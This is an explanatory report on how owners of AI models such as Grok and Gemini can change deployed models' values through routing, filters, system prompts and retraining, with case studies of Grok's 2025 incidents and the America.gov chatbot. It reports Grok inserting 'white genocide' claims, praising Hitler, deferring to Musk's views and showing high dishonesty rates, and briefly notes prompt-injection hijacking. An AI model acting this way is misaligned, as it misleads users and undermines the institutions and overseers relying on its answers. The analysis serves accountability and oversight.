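# When an AI Model's Owner Changes Its Values: Risks and Safeguards for Agencies and Firms That Build on It

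## What a model's owner can change, and who depends on it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given instructions and a question, it produces an answer one token (a word fragment) at a time. A handful of companies train the most capable models. Most agencies and firms that want to use one rent access through an API, the interface through which their software sends text to the company's system and gets a reply. The model's owner is the company that controls the model and the system that serves it. A downstream institution is an agency or firm whose service depends on a model it does not own. Renting is cheap and quick, but it lets the owner change how the institution's service behaves without touching anything the institution controls.

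America.gov is a recent example of what such a change might look like from outside. The White House launched the site on 29 September 2026 as a chatbot for questions about federal services. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). At first the chatbot replied that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that it began replying that it could not answer "political questions" while President Trump was still speaking at the launch. At about 9:15 the next morning, it refused to tell Lotz (2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*) who had won, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. By the time the article came out, Lotz was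 getting the original answers again.

No outsider has established whether anyone made a change, who did, or what they changed. Fortune's headline credited the White House, but the story offers no evidence for that. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. The question may be so borderline that chance determines whether the model treats it as too political. Gemini and Grok may handle it differently. Or the site may have served stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation said the guardrails could also be tilting answers towards what the president or his party wants. An overnight edit by Google or xAI could have produced the same mixture of answers. There is no evidence of one, but visitors to the site would have had no way to tell.

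### The layers between a question and an answer

A request to a deployed model passes through several layers, each of which someone can edit. The list below gives their usual order, but products differ. An assistant that searches the web, for example, may go through the middle layers several times before it answers.

| Layer | How a change happens | When it takes effect | Way back | What the customer sees |
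|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The owner points a model name, or part of the traffic, at a different model or machine | At once | Point it back | Often nothing |
| Input filter | The owner edits or replaces the program that screens requests | At once | Restore the old filter | A refusal, often without a reason |
| Owner's system prompt | Someone edits a text file | Next conversation | Restore the old text | Nothing, unless the owner publishes it |
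| Customer's system prompt | The customer edits its own text | Next request | Restore the old text | All of it |
| Retrieved material and tools | Anyone edits a source page, or the owner alters a built-in search tool | When the system next fetches the page | Block or correct the source | Its own documents; for web search, perhaps only links |
| Weights | The owner trains the model further, then swaps the new version in | After hours to months of training | Reload the old weights, if the owner kept them | A new version name, if the owner gives it one |
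| Output filter | The owner or the cloud host edits the program that screens answers | At once | Restore the old filter | A blocked or replaced answer |

Routing decides which copy of which model gets the request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists routing changes that some providers might make without telling users, such as switching to lighter models at peak hours or serving different variants for different kinds of query. xAI, by contrast, pledges in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models".

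Routing matters for values because models from the same owner can differ a lot. xAI measures honesty with MASK, a set of questions that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it asserts when asked neutrally. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 43%. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports 72% for a faster coding model. xAI attributes this rate partly to safety training that taught the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent. Rerouting requests from Grok 4 to Grok Code Fast 1 would speed up answers but make dishonest ones more likely.

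A model's owner can filter both what goes into the model and what comes out. xAI runs model-based input filters on Grok 4, in both the chat product and the API, that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Those categories are narrow, but no technical barrier stops an owner from adding a topic, which would immediately be blocked in every service behind the filter. Customers will struggle to tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model itself. For example, America.gov's stock line about not providing "political commentary" could have come from a filter, an instruction or training.

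System prompts are standing instructions placed before the user's message, and a model used through an API may receive two, one from its owner and one from the customer. xAI says it inserts its own safety prompt before every conversation with Grok Code Fast 1, then adds any system message the customer wrote. The model is trained to give the safety policy the highest priority, followed by the rest of the system prompt and then the user's instructions.

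The customer controls its own prompt but not how closely the model follows it. In an automated audit for xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI gave its models system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4 complied in 16% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI calls the rise a side effect of better instruction-following. An agency that kept its prompt unchanged through that upgrade could find that the model behaves differently.

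Unlike the other layers, retrieved material can change when neither the owner nor the institution has done anything. America.gov draws on about 29,000 government websites, any of which may be rewritten on any day. Web search brings in even less controlled material. In July 2025 xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler"; the developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the explanation. When asked for its opinion, the model had also searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's founder, might have said. xAI edited the prompt to stop this, and its developers noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder (2025) reported. An owner can edit a prompt in minutes, but changing the weights takes longer.

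### Why one sentence can alter unrelated answers

At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The scores depend on the weights (the numbers set by training) and on all the text so far (the owner's prompt, the customer's prompt, any retrieved pages and the question). No separate step filters out irrelevant instructions. A sentence in the system prompt is therefore an input to every answer on every subject, and only training keeps it from influencing answers to unrelated questions.

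In May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok about a shortstop's statistics. Grok answered, then gave an unprompted monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI later said that an unauthorised edit had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

Owners also use system prompts for purposes most customers would welcome. To test Grok 4 for political slant, xAI asks mirrored questions ("Are conservatives more violent than liberals" and the reverse) and has a second model score the difference in tone from 0 to 1. With xAI's prompt in place, the API version averaged 0.36. The model card gives no score without the prompt, but xAI reports that adding it "sharply reduces" both deception and political bias. If that's right, some of the even-handedness an API customer is paying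 for comes from the prompt, and xAI could remove it by deleting a paragraph of text, without changing the model's weights.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than its prompt. The owner trains the model on example answers or rewards the answers it prefers, and each step typically changes all the weights slightly. Chauvin and colleagues point to earlier research in which fine-tuning in one domain changed a model's answers in others. A fine-tuned change also reaches further than a prompt edit because it is present wherever those weights run, under every customer's prompt. The owner can't undo it by deleting a sentence. It can reload the previous weights and lose whatever else the update improved, or train again and hope the second correction has fewer side effects than the first.

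### The chat product and the API

The owner of a model such as Grok or Claude usually sells it in at least two forms, as a finished chat product for consumers and through an API for software developers. The layers differ between the two. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt in its Claude apps, and "these updates do not apply to the Claude API". xAI has put its own text in both forms. Its chat version of Grok 4 accepts no custom system prompt. Its API does, but xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that, for that model, the company added a fixed prefix to the customer's text to remind the model of its safety policy.

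Developers publish prompts for their consumer products. xAI commits to doing so in the Grok 4 card, but an API customer can learn little from those prompts about the prefix on its own requests. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search off, and does not publish the other versions. Even the published text may be incomplete. xAI staff were updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison found that wording xAI blamed for antisemitic output in July 2025 did not appear anywhere in their history.

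The two products can run different models. In August 2026 xAI released Grok 4.6 through its API, coding tools and Microsoft Office add-ins, with the web and mobile apps to follow.

A scandal involving an owner's chat product is decent evidence about how the owner runs its systems, but much weaker evidence about what its API customers received. Those customers may have seen nothing if the fault was in the consumer prompt, but if it was in the weights, any of them using the same model got it too.

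### What counts as a value change

A value change is a change in what a model favours, refuses, asserts or treats as trustworthy. America.gov's move from answering to refusing would qualify if it was systematic. VentureBeat reported that users found an instruction in Grok 3's prompt to avoid sources naming Musk or Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation. That instruction would also qualify, because it changed which sources the model treated as trustworthy. The term is neutral, so it also covers the change that xAI's prompt against political slant produces.

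A model can also get worse at its job without any change in its values, which is a different problem. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, though at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The two problems can overlap, since a model that follows instructions badly may also follow its refusal policy badly.

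Random variation is hard to rule out as the reason a model's answers differ. Models are designed to choose each token by a random draw. The scores used in that draw also vary slightly between identical requests, depending on which machine handles the request and which other customers' requests it is processing. If a model refuses a borderline question 40% of the time, two people who each ask once will get different treatment 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), even though the model hasn't changed. A change in the model's values would shift its refusal rate, and no single conversation can reveal that shift. This is the main reason to be careful with the America.gov screenshots.

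A security breach concerns access, and it can leave the model's values unchanged, as when a thief copies customer records. An insider who rewrites the prompt does change those values, and may steal nothing. In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. This worked in 33% of attempts against Grok 4.20 in xAI's tests. Hijacking can do real damage, but it doesn't change the model for the next user.

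Value changes can also be authorised, unauthorised or accidental. eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4* recounts that in July 2025 Musk announced an improved Grok, whose prompt told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. That change was authorised. The May edit was unauthorised, according to xAI. A faulty update or a routing error is accidental. Of three incidents with Grok's prompt on X in 2025, xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Outsiders mostly have to take the owner's word for which kind of change occurred. They can't tell from the model's output, because the same sentence in a prompt has the same effect whoever typed it. The difference matters when a customer complains, because an owner will want to reverse an unauthorised edit but may well defend an authorised one.

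### The supply chain

Other parties usually stand between the owner and the public, and some add their own layers, such as content filters. Cloud hosts run or resell the model. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), its catalogue page for the model, gives an unusually blunt warning that the company's evaluations found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered through the same Azure service. Microsoft tells customers to add safety messages and its own content filter, and to run their own tests before deployment because the filter may miss some kinds of harm. Gateways such as OpenRouter also resell access to hundreds of models from dozens of providers.

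An integrator then builds the service. The National Design Studio, a White House team, did this for America.gov. USAi, a federal platform, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others through one interface. The deploying institution runs the service and is responsible for it. GSA does this for America.gov and also arranges access to models for the rest of the government. GSA (2025) announced a deal giving federal agencies Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 per organisation until March 2027, a price so low that an agency could come to depend on them with almost no budget.

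The public, at the end of the chain, knows the least about the models it depends on. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) noted that America.gov doesn't prominently identify its models. The site assures visitors that the accuracy of its answers is "never influenced by third parties", even though models from two outside companies generate them. From 2027, it is due to handle applications and enrolment for services such as Medicare.

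## The changes made to Grok in 2025

Grok's answers changed abruptly four times in 2025 in ways that users noticed and xAI then explained publicly. Two of the changes affected the Grok account on X, xAI's social network, where anyone who types "@grok" in a post gets a public reply. The other two affected the Grok chat assistant, whose answers stay private unless somebody posts a screenshot. The worse scandals came from the account on X, where strangers could read and compare the replies as they appeared. An agency or bank that had built a service on Grok would have had no such audience checking its answers.

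### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users asked Grok 3 who the biggest misinformation spreader was, with the "Think" setting on to display the model's reasoning. The reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump. The instruction, in the part of the system prompt that governs search, was to avoid sources that call either man a spreader of misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reproduced the behaviour once. By Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again.

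Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit the same day. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture and had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin replied that the code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported. That answer is hardly more reassuring, because it means xAI had a review process that failed to stop an instruction shielding the company's owner from criticism.

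Users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt. Babuschkin wrote at the time that the company did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Babuschkin had deleted that post by July, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

Removing the instruction may not have restored Grok's earlier answers. When outsiders tested Grok in April, it no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation on X, though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) raises the possibility that xAI was using other controls, such as fine-tuning. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because Grok searches the web before it answers, and by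 April many articles about the episode were online and could have changed its answers.

### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account on X. People who asked it about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a wrestling match or a photograph of a dog got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are the victims of an organised racial killing campaign. When some users told Grok that it was off topic, it apologised and went back to discussing "white genocide".

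Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern first, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. 404 Media reported that the replies went on for "a few hours". xAI said to the minute when the edit began but did not say when it was removed. X then appears to have deleted many of the replies, which makes the episode harder to reconstruct.

xAI explained itself on the night of 15 May. It called the edit unauthorised and a breach of company policy, and it admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). This was a different failure from February's, when reviewers had apparently had the chance to stop the edit. xAI did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that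 it did not disclose what had happened to them either.

Many people suspected Musk of being behind the edit. The day before it, he had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, claiming that each represented a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the monument commemorates farmers of every race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports this sequence but acknowledges that there is no proof he was involved. It is equally plausible that an employee made the edit to please him.

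xAI never published the text of the edit. The only version in circulation comes from Grok, and AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reproduces it with a warning that the model may have made it up. In this version, Grok was to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect it in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". Those words would explain the baseball replies perfectly. But a language model asked to account for odd behaviour can easily compose an instruction that fits. Grok's statements about itself also conflicted. It told some users that it had orders to treat the claim as real, and it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

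A second problem surfaced on 15 May, when Grok said it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the same edit, since the alleged text also included an instruction to stay sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI did not confirm the link. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both topics from mainstream academic sources.

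xAI made three promises after this episode. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, so that, in words CNBC Africa quotes, "we can respond faster if all other measures fail".

### July: one change in public and one out of sight

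The July failure followed a change that Musk wanted and had announced. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. He then asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) collected replies that included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions.

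By 6 July, xAI had added the line about "politically incorrect" claims to its published prompts, along with an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. An update two months earlier had only instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025).

The other change, which no outsider could have seen, came at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. xAI updated code upstream of the Grok account, and the update attached a block of instructions that the company had retired. The block is known because xAI printed it in a statement on 12 July, which *Groks instructies*, a private Dutch site, reproduces in full. The instructions told Grok that it was "maximally based" (internet slang for blunt and unapologetic) and not afraid to offend the politically correct, and that it should reply just like a human and reflect the tone of the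 post it was answering.

The next day the account praised Hitler as the man best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". It called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames are often involved in left-wing extremism. xAI's staff noticed the problem during the morning and switched off the account's replies at 3:13 PM, just over 16 hours after the update. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content.

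To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour stopped. It settled on three lines, about offending people, matching the tone of the post, and replying like a human. Together they made Grok put engagement ahead of its other instructions. In a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it. xAI deleted the block, replayed the threads that had triggered the behaviour, and rebuilt the surrounding code. It also said it had added monitoring and new checks before release.

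Musk gave a shorter account at the time, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits the line about tone, but it doesn't explain why some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

### Mid-July: Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and within two days users had found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, then cited his stance in its reasoning. It did the same for abortion and immigration. It did not do so when asked for the best type of mango.

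Grok 4's system prompt did not tell it to search for Musk's opinions. It asked for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison, who reproduced the searches, thinks the model treated a question about what "you" think as a question about Musk because xAI built the model and Musk owns xAI. In support of this explanation, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 gave a longer answer with arguments for both sides when a user asked whom "one" should support. xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison on 15 July. This value change therefore came with a new set of weights and could have happened without anyone intending it.

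xAI responded with text. It told Grok that its answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". A second edit dealt with questions about Grok's own identity and told the model not to trust third-party sources on that subject or search for them. Willison (2025) noticed that xAI later had to add ", even when asked" to the end of that instruction, so the first wording had presumably left a gap.

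On 8 July xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's published prompt. On 11 July it told Grok not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Counting the edits of 6 July and the ones about Musk's views, xAI changed what Grok should trust or assert at least five times in ten days, not including the unpublished code update.

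Musk thought prompts were the wrong tool. On 12 July he wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt" without success. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the large model that xAI trains before it adds any instructions. In the same post, reproduced in Maginative (2025), he promised that the next foundation model, version 7, would be much better.

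Musk had already described a more drastic plan in June. Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and xAI would then retrain it on the result. Axios reported this together with his call for "divisive facts". xAI has released several models since, including Grok 4.1, 4.20 and 4.6. These releases show that training continued, but not that xAI rewrote the corpus, or that training rather than a line in the prompt now keeps Grok from consulting Musk's posts.

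Prompts could still change individual answers quickly. Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a concern he often raises (WBUR, 2025).

| When and where | What changed | Origin, by xAI's account | How long | Who noticed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 February, Grok 3 chat assistant | Instruction to ignore sources saying Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee acting alone; reviewers missed it | Gone by Sunday morning; start unclear | Users reading the prompt and the model's reasoning | Instruction removed |
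| 14 May, Grok account on X | Prompt edit that produced "white genocide" replies | An unauthorised edit that bypassed review | A few hours | Users and reporters | Prompt restored; three promises |
| 6 July, published prompts | Media "biased"; "politically incorrect" claims allowed | Deliberate | Removed from Grok 3's prompt on 8 July; permission back on 15 July | Reporters reading GitHub | Temporary removal |
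| 7–8 July, Grok account on X | Retired instructions attached to the prompt | A faulty code update | About 16 hours | Users and xAI staff | Replies switched off, block deleted, code rebuilt |
| 9–15 July, Grok 4 chat assistant | Searches for Musk's views before giving an opinion | The model's own inference | About six days | Users reading the model's search log | New lines in the prompt; model fix promised |

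### Checking the explanations against the published prompts

The July explanation is the easiest to check because xAI was publishing prompts by then. Awkwardly for the company, Willison could not find the line it blamed first, about not being afraid to offend people, in the published history. Another line in the same block, about not blindly deferring to mainstream authority or media, closely resembles the published May update. The retired block therefore looks like an unpublished variant of the public prompt.

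If xAI stopped using the block before it began publishing its prompts in mid-May, the block would never have reached GitHub, and calling it "deprecated" is accurate. If xAI used the block at any time after that, the published record was incomplete. xAI did not say in its statement when it retired the block, so it is unclear which happened. Either way, someone who read every published prompt on the evening of 7 July would have had no warning of what the account was about to do.

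Some observers instead blamed the published "politically incorrect" line, a view encouraged by xAI's deletion of it late on 8 July. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who thought the line might have caused the outburst. The timing fits xAI's explanation better, because the line had been in place since about 6 July and the posts praising Hitler came hours after the code update. Grok 4 also launched with a similar permission in its prompt, and xAI restored it on 15 July. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Grok 4 was a different model and the chat assistant wasn't replying inside hostile threads. The two instructions may also have worked together.

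xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* also quotes, is harder to accept. Musk blamed the foundation model on the day xAI published the claim. The two explanations can both be partly right. The code update explains why the outburst began on 8 July, and the training data may explain why so little encouragement was enough to cause it. But xAI's statement gave customers only the more reassuring explanation.

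Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who built the company's tools for collecting training data and inspecting model behaviour, disputes even that half. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. In the complaint his lawyers filed (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026), Kim says that the July episode came from "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models, and that xAI wrote them instead of fixing the bias itself.

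Both Kim and xAI blame instructions, but Kim disputes that they came back by accident. The complaint cites no internal document on this point, and it ties the instructions to Grok 4, whereas according to Czopek, Grok 3 ran on X until 9 July. Kim was in a position to know, but he is suing for damages, and no court has ruled on his account.

There is much less to test for the February and May changes. xAI confirmed the wording of the February instruction after users had already found it. In May, it published the prompt only after fixing it, so the public record starts with the corrected version. AI Futures Project notes that some people thought the May instruction had entered through a separate tool rather than the prompt, in which case publishing prompts would not have exposed it.

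### What became of the promises

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts for about six months. The repository went up in May 2025, and journalists used it to spot the July edits within a day or so. Willison judged the manual updating "clearly not adequate". On the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, the repository's last update is dated 18 November 2025. In September 2026 that date had not moved, although the company was still updating its other repositories.

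It is unlikely that the prompts stayed the same for ten months, because xAI released new models in that time. In August 2026 alone, it announced Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's agent platform. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI as one.

xAI's promise of extra review covered only employees' edits to the prompt. Eight weeks later, a code update changed the prompt without any employee having to edit its text. xAI says it already tested each new model with the account's prompt and tools before release, but either those tests missed the retired block or the update never went through them. A check on the finished text that the model receives would have caught both the May and July changes.

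Round-the-clock monitoring also worked poorly in July. The faulty update went live at 11 PM on 7 July. By xAI's own account, staff saw bad replies "on the morning" of 8 July and switched off Grok's account at 3:13 PM. Even if they noticed only at noon, the account stayed up for another three hours while it was praising Hitler. There may have been little to see overnight, when fewer people were posting, but the response was slow during the day.

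xAI's July promises of better monitoring and pre-release checks are ones that outsiders cannot verify. Kim's complaint is discouraging about them, if it is accurate. He says he moved to the safety team full time after the July episode and found that the latest Grok model systematically discriminated against some racial groups. He sent a report to xAI's legal department in August and later presented the findings to Musk. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder he reported to, dismissed him on 15 September 2025, in the week he was due to demonstrate the work to the leadership. Most of the safety team left afterwards, he says. In his telling Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba resisted it.

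Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and repeated parts of his account to the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a SpaceX government-relations manager, told the same hearing that she did not know about his dismissal. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that council speaker Julie Menin said afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath, but the exchange did not establish what happened inside xAI.

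The clearest later change in what Grok refuses came from outside pressure. Its image generator had let users produce sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. *Наказали за адекватность* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in January 2026, after a Canadian regulator opened an investigation, xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Most customers would want this restriction, but xAI still changed the model's behaviour on its own schedule.

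### Whether API customers were affected

Users and reporters found the May and July failures on the Grok account on X, and xAI also said they occurred there. It described the May edit as a change to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X". It was more definite about July: "No other services relying on any xAI Grok LLM were affected." If these statements are accurate, a company that built on the API would have seen nothing unusual on either day.

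Some independent evidence supports this. New York Times reporters later used the API to recreate the account's old behaviour, and had to supply xAI's historical prompts themselves. Without those prompts, the version sold to businesses gave markedly more neutral political answers. The slant therefore came mostly from the prompts xAI added to its public product. But because the reporters ran their test afterwards, it can't show what the API returned on 14 May or 8 July. Customers who didn't keep their own logs have only xAI's word for those two days.

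No prompt told Grok 4 to search for Musk's opinions, so the tendency was presumably in the weights, which API customers also use. A customer that gave Grok 4 a search tool and asked for its view on immigration could have seen the same behaviour. xAI's fix might not have reached that customer, because the repository xAI edited holds prompts for "our Grok chat assistant" and the account on X. The known examples all come from the chat assistant, and nobody has measured the risk to API customers.

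If Kim's claim about racial bias holds up, it would matter even more to API customers, because he attributes the bias to how xAI first trained the model. Every product running on those weights would then have it. The complaint filed by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight does not specify which groups the model favoured or by how much, and xAI has not published Kim's August 2025 report.

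## How a change reaches agencies and firms

An owner's change to a model affects an institution only when a person or program there acts on an altered answer. This can happen within seconds with a public chatbot, but usually takes longer with a drafting or analysis tool, because the employee who asked for the answer and then whoever reads the document must first accept it. An agent (a program that lets the model choose and carry out steps, such as submitting a form) may act before anyone reads its output. The US government already uses public chatbots and drafting or analysis tools, and plans to let America.gov handle applications as well as questions.

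### Grok in the US government

GSA's 42-cent offer of Grok is open to every federal agency, though that doesn't show how many took it up. The offer followed delays that FedScoop connected with xAI's controversies. GSA also announced that xAI would commit dedicated engineers to help agencies build Grok into their work. Agencies that accept this help will probably get more out of Grok and find it harder to stop using it.

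Use at the Pentagon is better documented. GenAI.mil is its platform for commercial AI models, open to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. In December 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* that Grok would join the platform in early 2026. Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, under the supplier name Starshield AI and cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT joined the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

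By then, over 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War. None of them had used Grok there, because the platform had offered only Google's Gemini until that day. In late September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure, but it also covers the whole platform. It is unclear how much of the Pentagon's work now depends on Grok.

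Under the December notice, users would also get "real-time global insights from the X platform". The August announcement doesn't mention that feature. If Grok on GenAI.mil does draw on X, Musk's companies control both the model and one of its sources. Changing which posts X promotes or removes could then alter Grok's answers without any edit to the model.

### A public chatbot

America.gov's refusals on 29 and 30 September covered more than the 2020 election. The chatbot also refused to answer questions from Weissert and colleagues at the Associated Press about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions, and from Lotz about the attack of 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace. But on 30 September it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).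 The pattern would fit a new rule against "political" topics that didn't cover inflation statistics, or a model that was inconsistent about what counts as political. One of Lotz's colleagues in Florida got different responses to "Who won the 2020 election?" and to a question about what federal sources say.

Chance seems an unlikely explanation when several reporters get refusals on several questions, but their screenshots may not be independent evidence if the site stores answers. If it gave one stored refusal to everyone who asked the same question over the next two hours, a dozen screenshots could all show the same randomly generated answer.

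Neither the White House nor GSA explained who changed the answers, if anyone did. The White House told Lotz only that the site "will continue to be updated", and GSA did not immediately respond to questions about its guardrails. The first refusals came during the launch, when the people running the site had the most reason to be watching and could edit their own instructions in minutes. That makes them a more likely source of the change than Google or xAI. This is only an inference, but if it's right, America.gov shows how a value change looks to the public and isn't a case of an owner imposing one on a customer.

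Whoever was responsible, the White House took the reputational cost. Few visitors would think to blame Google or xAI.

Liability for a chatbot's wrong advice depends on who runs the chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A US agency has more protection. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a man had lost six months of disability pension after following a federal employee's wrong advice. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover the money, because no statute authorised the payment. Someone who loses a federal benefit by following America.gov's advice would probably have to bear the loss too.

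An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a benefits agency's chatbot answers 20,000 queries a day, spread evenly over the 24 hours. The model's owner makes a change that stays live for 16 hours, about as long as xAI's July failure, and 2% of the queries are on the affected topic:

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{16}{24} \times 0.02 \approx 267$$

About 267 people get an altered answer. If staff check 100 random answers a day, they will read about 67 in that time, and there is a 26% chance (0.98 to the power of 67) that none of those will be altered. If they find one or two, they still have to recognise that something is wrong.

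The 2% assumption matters most. In May 2025, an edit about South Africa also affected replies about baseball. If a change like that altered every answer, the agency's chatbot could give 13,333 bad answers in 16 hours, but staff would probably notice within minutes and switch it off. A change confined to one topic does less damage per hour but can last much longer.

### A drafting or analysis tool

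Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A person familiar with OpenAI's side told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most of the military's work is unclassified and routine, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Department of War suggests that staff who buy equipment and services use Grok for market research.

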